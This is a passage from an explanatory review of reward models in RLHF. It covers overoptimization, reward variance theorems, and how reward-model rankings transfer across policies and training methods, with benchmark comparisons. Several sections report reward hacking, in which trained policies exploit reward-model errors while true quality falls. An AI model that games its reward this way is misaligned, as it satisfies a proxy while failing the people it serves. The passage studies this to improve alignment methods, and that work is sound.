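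Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing replies instead of training policies, but other researchers have found overoptimization in training runs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods well, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models, which read both images and text, at sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters. In one experiment with the smallest model, the reward rose steadily while a trusted score fell, and the rate of reward hacking reached 42.6%.

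Training with an imperfect reward model can make quality rise and then fall, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other possible patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. For example, a reward model whose only error is to add the same amount to every score still ranks all replies correctly, so best-of-N sampling with it never does harm. The result depends on whether training favors the replies that the reward model overrates.

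The decline can also start at very different times. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies of several sizes with the same reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and the two smaller policies at about step 460, near the end of the run.

### Scores that are too similar to teach much

Overoptimization happens when training goes too far. Training can also barely get started, even with a reward model that ranks every reply correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* explains this with reward variance:

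reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − r̄(x))²

The average covers the replies y that the policy is likely to give to prompt x, and r̄(x) is their mean score. The variance is low if these replies get nearly the same score, even if the reward model scores unlikely replies very differently. Accuracy doesn't measure how much the scores of likely replies differ.

Policy training changes the probability of each reply in proportion to how far its score is from the average. If every likely reply scores close to the average, the policy hardly changes. The paper's first theorem makes this precise. Let V be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The time until the policy's average reward has risen by a chosen amount is at least

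c · V^(−1/3)

where c depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum reply length, and how strongly the policy's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. This applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score. It is only a lower limit, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast improvement.

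The proof starts from the known result that low reward variance makes the gradient small. The gradient determines the direction and size of each training step. The paper shows that the gradient also can't grow quickly after the first few steps, because the quantities that control its growth shrink along with the variance. The policy's parameters therefore stay near their starting values for a long time, and so does the average of any reward.

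The second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, while an almost completely inaccurate one can produce it quickly. The accurate model ranks every reply correctly but gives them all nearly the same score. The inaccurate model gives one good reply a high score and the rest low scores, mostly in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible replies, it may rank as few as 0.2% of pairs correctly. The training time with the inaccurate model is at most proportional to one divided by the starting probability of the good reply, so this model works best if the policy already writes that reply fairly often.

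A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy. At almost every level, some reward models improve a chat model quickly and others slowly, so you can't tell them apart by accuracy alone. This doesn't mean that accuracy does harm.

The third theorem shows that which reward model is better can depend on the policy being trained. Suppose P and Q are both good replies, and one reward model gives a high score only to P and another only to Q. A policy that often writes P but almost never Q learns quickly from the first and extremely slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes Q but almost never P, even if both policies are equally good at the start.

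All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from a sample of replies. The second and third also assume a "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each possible reply and so learns nothing about one polite refusal from the score of another. The first theorem also covers ordinary language models.

Best-of-N sampling avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores. The paper proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method, however close together the scores are.

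### Testing reward variance on language models

The paper's main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, as the policy and ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward. The team trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, each with a different mixture of replies from the starting policy and the UltraFeedback dataset. They also made a copy of the true reward with the same rankings but smaller gaps between scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale, then trained the policy three times with each one using RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO.

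| Reward used to train the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on policy replies only | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% policy replies | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% policy replies | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% policy replies | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| UltraFeedback replies only | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
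| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The perfectly accurate reward with smaller gaps improved the policy's true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training with one of the reward models worked better than training with the true reward. With longer training, true quality leveled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could start to fall.

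After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's replies. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the team had designed to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models. It makes sense that combining the two measures helps, though, because a policy needs to improve both quickly and in the right direction.

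The team also tried four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on several policies of up to 3 billion parameters. The reward model that produced the largest true gain differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score of the four, at 65.4, but the highest reward variance for every policy. Policies trained with it improved the most by its own scores, but because its accuracy was poor, they did not improve the most in true quality.

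Rescaling the scores does not easily solve the problem of low variance. Multiplying them all by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, but it would also enlarge the random error, which can dominate the gradient estimates when the variance is low. In preliminary tests, rescaling did not change the pattern of results.

### Three replies and two reward models

A small example shows how an accurate reward model can lose to a bad one, and when it catches up. A tabular policy can give three replies to a prompt:

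| Reply | Starting probability | True reward | Score from reward model 1 | Score from reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49995 | 0 | 0.98 | −1 |
| B | 0.49995 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.0001 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Reward model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly. Reward model 2 ranks only A and B correctly relative to each other, and gives its highest score to the worst reply. But the policy almost always writes A or B. Reward model 1 scores these two only 0.02 apart, which gives a variance of about 0.0005, while reward model 2 scores them 1.9 apart, which gives a variance of about 0.90.

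With exact gradients and no KL penalty, training changes the policy's adjustable number for each reply at a rate of

probability of the reply × (its score − the average score)

At the start, the average true reward therefore rises by about 0.0025 per unit of training time with reward model 1 and 0.237 with reward model 2. The second is about 95 times as fast, because its gap between A and B is 95 times as large. C has almost no effect yet, since the policy gives it only once in 10,000 replies. Following the formula forward gives these averages:

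| Training time | True reward with reward model 1 | True reward with reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Without limit | 1 | −1 |

Reward model 2 eventually loses because of C. Once the policy gives B almost every time, its average score is close to 0.9, and C is the only reply that scores higher. C's probability then starts to grow, and eventually the policy gives nothing else. This takes hundreds of millions of units because C is so rare that it barely influences training. If C started at a probability of 1%, it would take only about 80,000 units. A flaw in a reward model can therefore stay hidden through an ordinary training run and appear when someone trains for longer or starts from a policy that makes the same mistake more often.

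A KL penalty changes the ending. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective gives each reply a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(score / β)

where β is now the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the final true reward is 0.55 with reward model 1 and almost 1 with reward model 2, so the inaccurate reward model wins however long training lasts. The penalty keeps C rare, but it also stops reward model 1 from acting on its small preference for B. With β at 0.01, the result reverses, and the final true rewards are 0.88 and −0.63.

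### What a score at one checkpoint measures

At time 10 in the example, a perfect chat benchmark would correctly score the policy trained with reward model 2 far higher, but that wouldn't show that reward model 2 is better at judging replies. A score at one checkpoint depends on how fast the policy learns from the reward model as well as whether it learns the right thing, and it can't show whether the policy is still improving or already getting worse. The reward curve can't show this either, because it often keeps climbing after other scores have peaked, as Lambert notes in course slides on RLHF.

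A stopping point fixed in advance can still come before one policy's peak and after another's. In Raychev and colleagues' matched comparisons, policies trained with verdict-only judges lost an average of 60 rating points between their peak and the final step, while those trained with reasoning judges lost 130. The policies trained with verdict-only judges led by an average of 126 points at the peaks, so comparing the final policies would have put their lead at almost 200.

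The most useful stopping rule depends on what the developer wants to know. A developer with a fixed computing budget should compare policies after the same number of steps, because a reward model that improves policies too slowly is of little use. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence reduces the advantage of speed and shows which reward model produces more improvement for a given amount of change in the policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence than best-of-N sampling for a similar effect, so this comparison works only within one training method. A developer who plans to stop each run at its best point should compare the best checkpoints, choosing them on one set of prompts and scoring them on another.

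A team can cover all of these cases by scoring several checkpoints from each run and plotting the results against both steps and KL divergence. This requires more evaluation but no further training, as long as the team saved the checkpoints.

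## Does a result carry over to another chat model or training method?

Even a comparison that plots every checkpoint usually covers only one starting policy and one training method. A developer applying the result will often start from a different chat model and may use a different training method. A few experiments have varied these while keeping the reward models the same, and one has tested how much a reward model's origin matters.

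### Seventeen reward models and one starting policy

*RewardBench 2* mainly presents an accuracy test in which a reward model picks the one good reply out of four, but it also reports PPO runs with 17 reward models. All runs started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an AI2 chat model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They used prompts from Tülu 3's preference data, with β at 0.05. The team scored the policies on nine tests and reported the best checkpoint for each reward model.

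The starting policy averaged 54.1 on these tests. A version of Tülu 3 trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. These are the results after PPO:

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, trained on its preference data (three also on Skywork's) | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tülu 3, trained with reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
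| Built on Tülu 3, trained only on Skywork's preference data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 |

For the nine reward models that matched the policy in both origin and prompts, accuracy made little difference. Their benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points, but their policies' scores differed by only 1.2. Ivison and colleagues found much the same with four reward models. The policy trained with the least accurate of the nine scored 60.2, and the one trained with the most accurate scored 59.8. Two of the nine have the same listed base model, data and settings, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, so chance could explain most of the spread. None of the nine policies clearly beat DPO. The best scored 0.4 points higher, and choosing the best checkpoint probably raised its score slightly by chance.

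Accuracy did identify the worst reward models. One picked the right reply only 6% of the time, when guessing would get 25%, and training with it lowered the policy's average score by 16 points.

### When the reward model comes from another chat model

The Llama-based reward models had the three highest benchmark scores and did best in best-of-N sampling, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. The most accurate of the 17 reward models produced a policy that scored 54.5, only 0.4 points above the starting policy. Another Llama-based reward model produced a policy that scored 56.4, no better than the policy from a reward model with reversed labels, whose benchmark score was 28 points lower.

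Reward models that differed only in their base model give a fairer comparison. With the same Tülu data and settings, the Tülu-based reward models led to scores of 59.5 and 60.3, and the Llama-based one to 56.4. With the combined Tülu and Skywork data, the Tülu-based reward model led to a score of 60.4, and the two Llama-based ones to 54.5 and 55.8. Switching from a Tülu to a Llama base model therefore lowered the score by three to six points.

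The policy's score dropped less when the reward model was trained on different prompts. With the same base model and settings, switching from Tülu's preference data to Skywork's lowered the score by one to two points. The two datasets also differ in their replies and in how they were labelled, so the prompts may not explain the whole drop.

*RewardBench 2* concludes that the reward model should have the same lineage as the policy, meaning that it should be built on the policy's starting model or a close relative from the same training process. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct count as different lineages because their later training differs, even though both come from the same raw language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the nine matched reward models were built on the final version of Tülu 3, after its reinforcement learning, and worked as well as those built on the starting policy.

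The experiment included only reward models that share Tülu's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because mixing tokenizers complicates the PPO code. This excluded reward models built on Qwen and other model families. The results show that using a reward model and a chat model that share a tokenizer and descend from a common model does not guarantee a good result. The experiment did not test pairs with less in common.

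The team also ran the mismatched reward models with a lower penalty (β = 0.0325), and the gap remained. A lower penalty lets the policy change more, so the Llama-based reward models probably didn't fail just because the policy was too constrained. A higher penalty would have been a better test of whether the policy was exploiting their errors. Reporting the best checkpoint partly accounts for such exploitation, because a policy that improved and then declined would still be scored at its peak.

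The cause is still unclear. The team compared how reward models ranked eight chat models' replies to 977 prompts, and found that each kind slightly favored replies from its own base model's lineage. A Llama-based reward model might therefore train Tülu to write more like Llama, but the experiment doesn't show that this would lower Tülu's test scores. The value function might also be the cause. PPO programs often start it as a copy of the reward model, as InstructGPT's did, and a copy of a Llama-based reward model might be worse at predicting the scores of Tülu's replies. If this is the cause, the problem should disappear with algorithms that have no value function.

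*RewardBench 2* advises developers to "take the recipe" of a successful reward model, not the finished model, and use the same data and settings to train a new reward model from their own chat model. There is some evidence that recipes carry over. In the paper's comparison of datasets, combining the Tülu and Skywork data gave the highest benchmark accuracy on all five base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

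But the recipe that scores higher on the benchmark can also produce worse policies. On all five of those base models, Skywork's data alone gave higher accuracy than Tülu's alone, yet reward models trained on Tülu's data produced better policies in PPO. A developer who copies a recipe should therefore include preference data on the kind of prompts the policy will train on.

### Thirteen reward models and four policies

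Shang and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether a ranking of reward models carries over to another policy, because the four small policies they trained with each of their 13 reward models came from three model families. The algorithm was RLOO, which has no value function. The table shows how much the policy's true reward rose with five of the reward models, and where each ranked among the 13:

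| Reward model | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo 2 1B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 0.374 (1st) | 0.457 (1st) | 0.218 (11th) | 2.257 (1st) |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.329 (2nd) | 0.403 (3rd) | 0.275 (2nd) | 2.011 (12th) |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 0.286 (4th) | 0.390 (joint 5th) | 0.234 (8th) | 2.213 (3rd) |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 0.272 (9th) | 0.390 (joint 5th) | 0.241 (5th) | 2.203 (6th) |
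| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.220 (13th) | −1.945 (13th) | 0.281 (1st) | −0.969 (13th) |

InternLM2-1.8B was the best reward model for OLMo and the worst for the other three policies. After the 1-billion-parameter Llama policy was trained with it, the policy's replies beat the original model's only 0.9% of the time, according to a GPT-4 judge. The standard deviation over three runs was 0.1, so all three runs did about equally badly. With a different set of training prompts, the same reward model and policy lost 0.69 on average with a standard deviation of 0.92, which suggests that the policy collapsed in some runs but not in others.

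Rank correlations calculated from the full results show how well the rankings carried over:

| | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo 2 1B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | – | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| OLMo 2 1B | – | – | −0.23 |

Results for the two Llama policies agreed best, those for Qwen agreed fairly well with both, and those for OLMo agreed with none of the others. But a few reward models account for much of the disagreement. Without InternLM2-1.8B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B, the correlation between OLMo and the larger Llama rises from 0.13 to about 0.68. Rankings may therefore carry over reasonably well for most reward models but very poorly for a few.

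The Qwen policy was a raw language model, and every reward model except InternLM2-1.8B raised its true reward by 2.0 to 2.3. Training with almost any sensible reward model can get a raw model to answer like an assistant, so the choice of reward model mattered less, relative to the total gain, than with OLMo.

These results show no clear sign that a reward model works better when it shares a base model with the policy. The best reward model for the Qwen policy was built on Llama. The table also includes two Skywork reward models from the same series, one sharing its base with the smaller Llama policy and the other with the Qwen policy. Both produced the same gain on that Llama policy, and the Llama-based one did slightly better on Qwen. Shang and colleagues report similar results with GRPO, which also has no value function.

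The DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues doesn't show a lineage effect either. The starting policy was a Llama model, but InternLM2-7B-Reward, from another family, produced a better policy than the Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B.

This pattern is consistent with the value function causing the trouble in PPO, but the experiments also differed in their policies, data and tests. Shang and colleagues trained with a very low learning rate, so their policies may not have changed enough for a mismatch to matter. A direct test would be to run PPO with the same mismatched reward models but start the value function from the policy instead.

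The idea that a reward model should learn from text like the policy's has more support. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) used GRPO and a Llama-based reward model to train Qwen3-8B-Base. The trained policy's win rate was 26.8% when the reward model learned from comparisons of the policy's own replies, and 22.4% when it learned from comparisons of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies, which were better but unlike the policy's. Using both kinds raised the win rate to 30.7% but didn't improve the score on HealthBench, a medical test. GPT-4.1 both labelled the comparisons and judged the wins, so the extra data may mostly have taught the policy to produce replies that GPT-4.1 rates highly. The experiment had no Qwen-based reward model, so it can't show whether lineage mattered.

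### Why the same error can help one policy and hurt another

A reward model's errors matter only if the policy writes the replies that the reward model scores wrongly. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy, that errors on sufficiently rare replies have almost no effect over a given length of training. They also show that some errors can help. In one of their examples, the best reply has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the others have −1. The policy initially gives the best reply 5% of the time and the mediocre one 50%.

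The average reward is then zero, so training strengthens the best reply at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre one at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The policy learns the mediocre reply eight times as fast and then gets stuck on it for a long time. With a reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre reply at −1, the policy goes straight to the best reply.

If another policy starts with the two probabilities reversed, it strengthens the best reply about 13 times as fast as the mediocre one even with correct scores, so the error makes little difference. This is another way in which the policy can affect which of two reward models is better, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* also proves.

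The size of the policy can matter even within one model family. In the matched comparisons by Raychev and colleagues, a verdict-only judge trained the better policy in every case except the one with the smallest policy, which had 0.6 billion parameters. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared training algorithms rather than reward models, but it found that their ranking changed between models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. This is another reason not to assume that a result from a small policy holds for a larger one.

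### What each training method requires of a reward model

Training methods use different parts of a reward model's output:

| Method | Replies the reward model scores | What affects the result |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N sampling | The unchanged policy's | Which reply comes first |
| DPO with pairs made in advance | Usually the starting policy's | Which reply in a pair is better |
| Online DPO | The current policy's | Which reply in a pair is better |
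| GRPO | The current policy's | Relative gaps within a group of replies |
| PPO | The current policy's | The size of the gaps |

Best-of-N sampling amplifies a reward model's errors less than PPO does because it can't make any reply more than N times as likely as before. A reply that the policy gives once in a million attempts stays rare even when N is 32. PPO has no such limit, so if the reward model overrates that reply, training can keep making it more common.

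Online DPO, which Raychev and colleagues used, requires more of a reward model than DPO with pairs made in advance, because the reward model has to keep ranking replies correctly as the policy changes.

PPO also depends on how far apart the scores are, which GRPO mostly removes. As *GOPO* (2026) describes, GRPO standardizes the scores of the replies to each prompt:

signal for a reply = (its score − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

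GRPO gives four replies scored 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 the same signals as four scored 0, 1, 2 and 3, ranging from about −1.34 to 1.34. A reward model whose scores are too close together for PPO could therefore work well with GRPO. But GRPO also magnifies meaningless differences between equally good replies.

Discarding the scale also affects how far a policy moves. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) trained policies on mixtures of rewards with versions of GRPO and DPO that ignore the scale. These policies moved about as far from the starting model as policies trained on a single reward. In PPO, larger gaps between scores act like a lower β. A reward model that beats another in PPO only because its scores are more spread out would therefore lose that advantage under these versions of GRPO or DPO.

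*GOPO* discards even the relative gaps and uses only the ranking. With a Qwen3-4B policy and a Skywork reward model, it gave better win rates than GRPO for most of training. Both methods used the same reward model, so its exact score differences may have added more noise than information.

Two algorithms can also reach about the same reward while moving the policy different distances from its starting point. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct against one reward model with PPO and, separately, with a version of GRPO that has no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The reward rose by 0.211 with PPO and 0.236 with GRPO, a difference within the margins of error. But the KL divergence from the starting policy was 0.434 with PPO and 0.778 with GRPO, and with GRPO it kept growing throughout training. If a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy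 moves away from its starting point, this version of GRPO is more likely to expose the problem.

The results in *RewardBench 2* show how much a ranking of reward models can change between methods. Best-of-N and PPO started from the same policy, but the rank correlation between their results was −0.36, excluding the three reward models with reversed labels. Excluding the three Llama-based reward models as well raises the correlation to 0.33. The two sets of tests overlap only partly, and the samples are small, but a developer who chose a reward model by its best-of-N results would have picked the one whose PPO policy scored 54.5.

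### How far a claim should reach

"Reward model A is better than reward model B" is too broad a conclusion for any of these experiments. A claim based on training results should name the starting policy, including its size and earlier training, as well as the training prompts, the algorithm, the KL penalty, the stopping rule and the tests. It should also say how each reward model relates to the policy. For example, *RewardBench 2* supports the following claim:

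Reward models built on Tülu produced better policies in PPO than those built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained on the same data. The policies' average scores over nine tests were three to six points higher. The PPO runs started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, used prompts from its preference data, and set β to 0.05.

A claim about chat models in general needs results from several policies, preferably from different families. If Shang and colleagues had tested only OLMo, InternLM2-1.8B would have looked like the best of the 13 reward models. Testing any one of their other three policies would have shown that it wasn't a safe general choice.

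## Can a fixed test set or best-of-N sampling replace the training run?

Few teams have enough compute to train several policies with every candidate reward model, so they use tests that need less, such as a fixed set of labelled replies or best-of-N sampling. Either test could replace training only if it ranked reward models in much the same order as the performance of the policies trained with them.

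### Borrowed prompts

RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected reply. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, divide them into four areas:

| Area | Pairs | A typical task for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Prefer a strong chat model's reply to a much weaker model's |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Reject a polished reply that answers a slightly different question |
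| Safety | 740 | Prefer a refusal when a request is dangerous, but not when it only sounds dangerous |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Prefer working code to nearly identical code with a bug |

The four areas count equally towards the final score, and a fifth section of older preference data counts half as much. Only that fifth section contains multi-turn data, so a high score is weak evidence that a reward model can judge long conversations.

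The separate scores can reveal weaknesses that an average would hide. Starling-RM-34B, the reward model behind the second Starling chat model, chose correctly in 91.9% of the harder MT-Bench pairs. On pairs where the rejected reply answered a similar but different question, it was right only 31.3% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

All the pairs in RewardBench's Chat area come from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Some are very easy, such as those that pair an MT-Bench reply rated 10 with one rated 1. Of the 20 best open models on RewardBench in 2024, 18 scored above 90% in this area, so it was hard to tell them apart by their Chat scores.

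Reusing public prompts also risks contamination, the presence of test material in training data. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that 5,402 prompts in its own preference data overlapped with 673 of the prompts in RewardBench. Another public collection, Preference 700K, overlapped with 800, more than a quarter of the test. Two prompts count as overlapping here if they share a run of more than seven words. The Skywork team's reward models scored higher after retraining on a cleaned version of the data, although people usually suspect contamination of inflating scores. Perhaps the shared prompts had come with replies or labels that didn't help on the test.

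Borrowed prompts can also make a test seem to predict chat performance better than it does. Suppose a team trains a reward model on AlpacaEval's prompts. The reward model does well on RewardBench's chat pairs because it has seen the prompts, and the policy does well on AlpacaEval for the same reason. Both scores rise even if the reward model is no better on anything else. Such overlaps are common in preference data. Lambert notes that UltraFeedback, which Ivison and colleagues used in their PPO experiments, shares prompts with TruthfulQA.

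Lambert and colleagues did not compare RewardBench scores with training results, but called doing so a "crucial next step". Frick and colleagues made the comparison for the nine reward models in their DPO experiment and found that higher RewardBench scores tended to go with lower Arena Scores.

The negative correlation may be due to chance. All nine reward models had high RewardBench scores, and in such a narrow range a weak positive correlation can easily turn negative. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the test. *RewardBench 2* found that scores on the old and new versions agreed less closely for outside developers' reward models than for those its own team had trained, and suggests such tuning as a possible reason.

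### Which measurements predict the votes?

Frick and colleagues built a test, PPE, from two kinds of data. The first is 16,038 pairs of replies from 20 chat models that visitors to Chatbot Arena voted on. The votes came from 6,120 people, and the prompts are in more than 121 languages.

The second kind has answers that a program can check. It consists of 2,555 prompts from existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following, with 32 replies to each. The team left out most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the replies were correct. All 32 replies to a prompt come from the same model, so a reward model can't do well just by recognizing which of two chat models is stronger. Using one model's replies is also closer to policy training, where the reward model compares replies from a single policy.

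The team calculated 12 measurements from these data and compared them with the Arena Scores of the nine trained policies. Simple accuracy on the human votes predicted the scores best. Measurements based on rank correlation, which compare the reward model's ranking of the 20 chat models with the voters' ranking, predicted almost nothing.

A reward model can rank chat models well even if it often misjudges single replies. Athene-RM-70B agreed with the voters on only 66.6% of pairs, but its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.93 with theirs. Each model appears in about 1,600 pairs, so many of the errors cancel out. In training, the reward model has to judge individual replies, and being able to rank different companies' models doesn't help with that.

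A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the results better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Suppose one reward model is right 70% of the time in all six categories of prompts, and another is right 75% of the time in five of them and 45% in the sixth. Both average 70%, but a policy trained with the second could learn to exploit its errors in the sixth category. Frick and colleagues offer this explanation, but one of their nine reward models, InternLM2-7B-Reward, doesn't fit it well. It scored the correct program higher in only 44% of the coding pairs with checkable answers, yet the policy trained with it came third. A weakness may matter only if the training prompts and the voters' questions often involve it.

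### How much can nine reward models prove?

The headline result is a correlation of 0.77 between PPE's measurements and the Arena Scores. To find its margin of error, statisticians first convert the correlation r to a scale on which the error is roughly bell-shaped:

z = ½ · log((1 + r) / (1 − r))

A correlation of 0.77 has a Fisher z of 1.02. With n reward models, the 95% margin on z is 1.96 / √(n − 3), which is 0.80 for nine models. Converting the ends of the range back to correlations gives an interval from 0.22 to 0.95.

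If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.77 means that the higher-scoring of two reward models trains the better policy about 78% of the time. At the ends of the interval, the figure would be 57%, which is only slightly better than chance, or 90%.

The interval also doesn't account for how many measurements the team tried. The team split them by category and by source test, which produced at least 74 correlations. If the measurements were all useless and independent, the chance that at least one would reach 0.77 with nine reward models would be about 40%. The actual chance is lower, because the measurements overlap heavily and accuracy was an obvious candidate from the start.

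A single reward model can also change the correlation a lot. The published average accuracies on the checkable pairs correlate with the Arena Scores at about 0.60. Leaving out Athene-RM-70B, which came first on both, lowers the correlation to about 0.33.

Part of PPE's success may come from its close ties to Chatbot Arena, which supplied the human test labels, most of the training prompts and the final votes. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena Scores for length and formatting, the measurements based on human votes predicted them slightly less well, while those based on checkable answers predicted them as well as before. Accuracy on the human votes therefore probably partly reflected Arena voters' preferences about style. A developer whose users have different preferences can't assume that the same accuracy will predict how satisfied those users are.

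### One good reply among several

*RewardBench 2* is designed to avoid the problem of borrowed prompts. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had typed to chat models, and the team checked that none of the prompts overlapped with 20 common tests. In most of the benchmark, the reward model has to pick the one good reply out of four.

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model should prefer |
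|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | An accurate reply to ones with errors, often subtle |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A reply that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Math | 183 | A correct solution to wrong ones |
| Safety | 450 | The appropriate response to a risky request |
| Focus | 495 | A reply to the actual question |
| Ties | 102 | Every correct answer to every wrong one |

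Unlike pairs, the last domain can test how a reward model scores several equally good answers, such as "red" and "green" when someone asks for a color of the rainbow. The reward model gets full credit only if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. If it favored "red" too strongly, a policy trained on it might learn to give that answer every time.

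The labels needed more care than those in a test built from famous models' replies. The team kept a factuality item only if two language models picked the same reply as accurate, which removed about 30% of the items. People checked every math item by hand because even strong models made mistakes in math. Reward models that did well on the first RewardBench scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark.

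*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also requires choices from longer lists, but covers a wider range of situations. It has 37 scenarios for helpfulness, such as translation and role play, and 12 for harmlessness, such as privacy and self-harm. GPT-4 graded replies from 14 language models on a scale of 1 to 5, and the team used the grades to build over 18,000 pairs of replies and a set of lists. A reward model passes a list only if it ranks the winning reply above every losing one.

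Lists are harder because one mistake is enough to fail. If a reward model had an independent 80% chance of being right about each loser, it would pass a list with three losers only 51% of the time. GPT-4o, used as a reward model, was right on 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs but only 63.9% of the lists.

The results also show that an overall score can mislead. Among the ten best models, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57, so models that ranked higher on one tended to rank lower on the other. The labels, which came from GPT-4, matched human annotators' verdicts only 75 to 78% of the time in a check of 200 pairs.

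### Checking the tests with best-of-N

*RewardBench 2* and *RMB* both used best-of-N sampling to check whether their benchmark scores predict downstream performance. This method takes little compute because the policy never changes. A team generates and grades the replies once, then finds which reply each new reward model would pick. With 16 replies to each of 500 prompts, a new reward model scores 8,000 replies without any training.

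Multi-turn conversations require many more pre-generated replies, because the second reply depends on which first reply the reward model chose. Covering every possible choice on MT-Bench would take 16 first replies to each question and 16 second replies to each of those, or 272 replies per question and 21,760 for the whole benchmark. A third turn would multiply the work again. The best-of-N checks in both papers used single-message tests, so they don't show whether either benchmark predicts performance in long conversations.

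*RewardBench 2* used Tülu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 replies to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the reply it scored highest for each prompt. The average quality of the selected replies correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores. Because there were so many reward models, the approximate 95% interval, 0.82 to 0.91, is much narrower than PPE's.

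This correlation is higher than it would be for a developer choosing among good reward models, because the models tested vary widely in quality. The paper gives full scores for the 17 reward models also used in PPO. Across these, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result is about 0.91, but it falls to about 0.65 without the three that the team deliberately trained on reversed labels.

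The choice of policy mattered too. The team first tried stronger chat models, but too many of their 16 replies were correct for the reward model's choice to make much difference. If each reply independently has a 95% chance of being right, all 16 are right 44% of the time, and even a reward model that chose at random would succeed on those prompts. The 0.87 comes from a weaker policy that produced a mix of right and wrong replies, and developers of stronger policies would need harder prompts to get such a mix.

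In *RMB*, each reward model picked one of five replies to each prompt, with prompts taken from harder chat and safety tests. Reward models that scored higher on the benchmark generally picked better replies. Scores on the benchmark's lists of replies predicted these results better than scores on its pairs did, and RewardBench scores predicted them poorly. But the check covered only reward models that output a number, and the paper's leaderboard has eight of these. Zhou and colleagues did not try PPO, which they considered too slow and unstable.

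### What best-of-N misses

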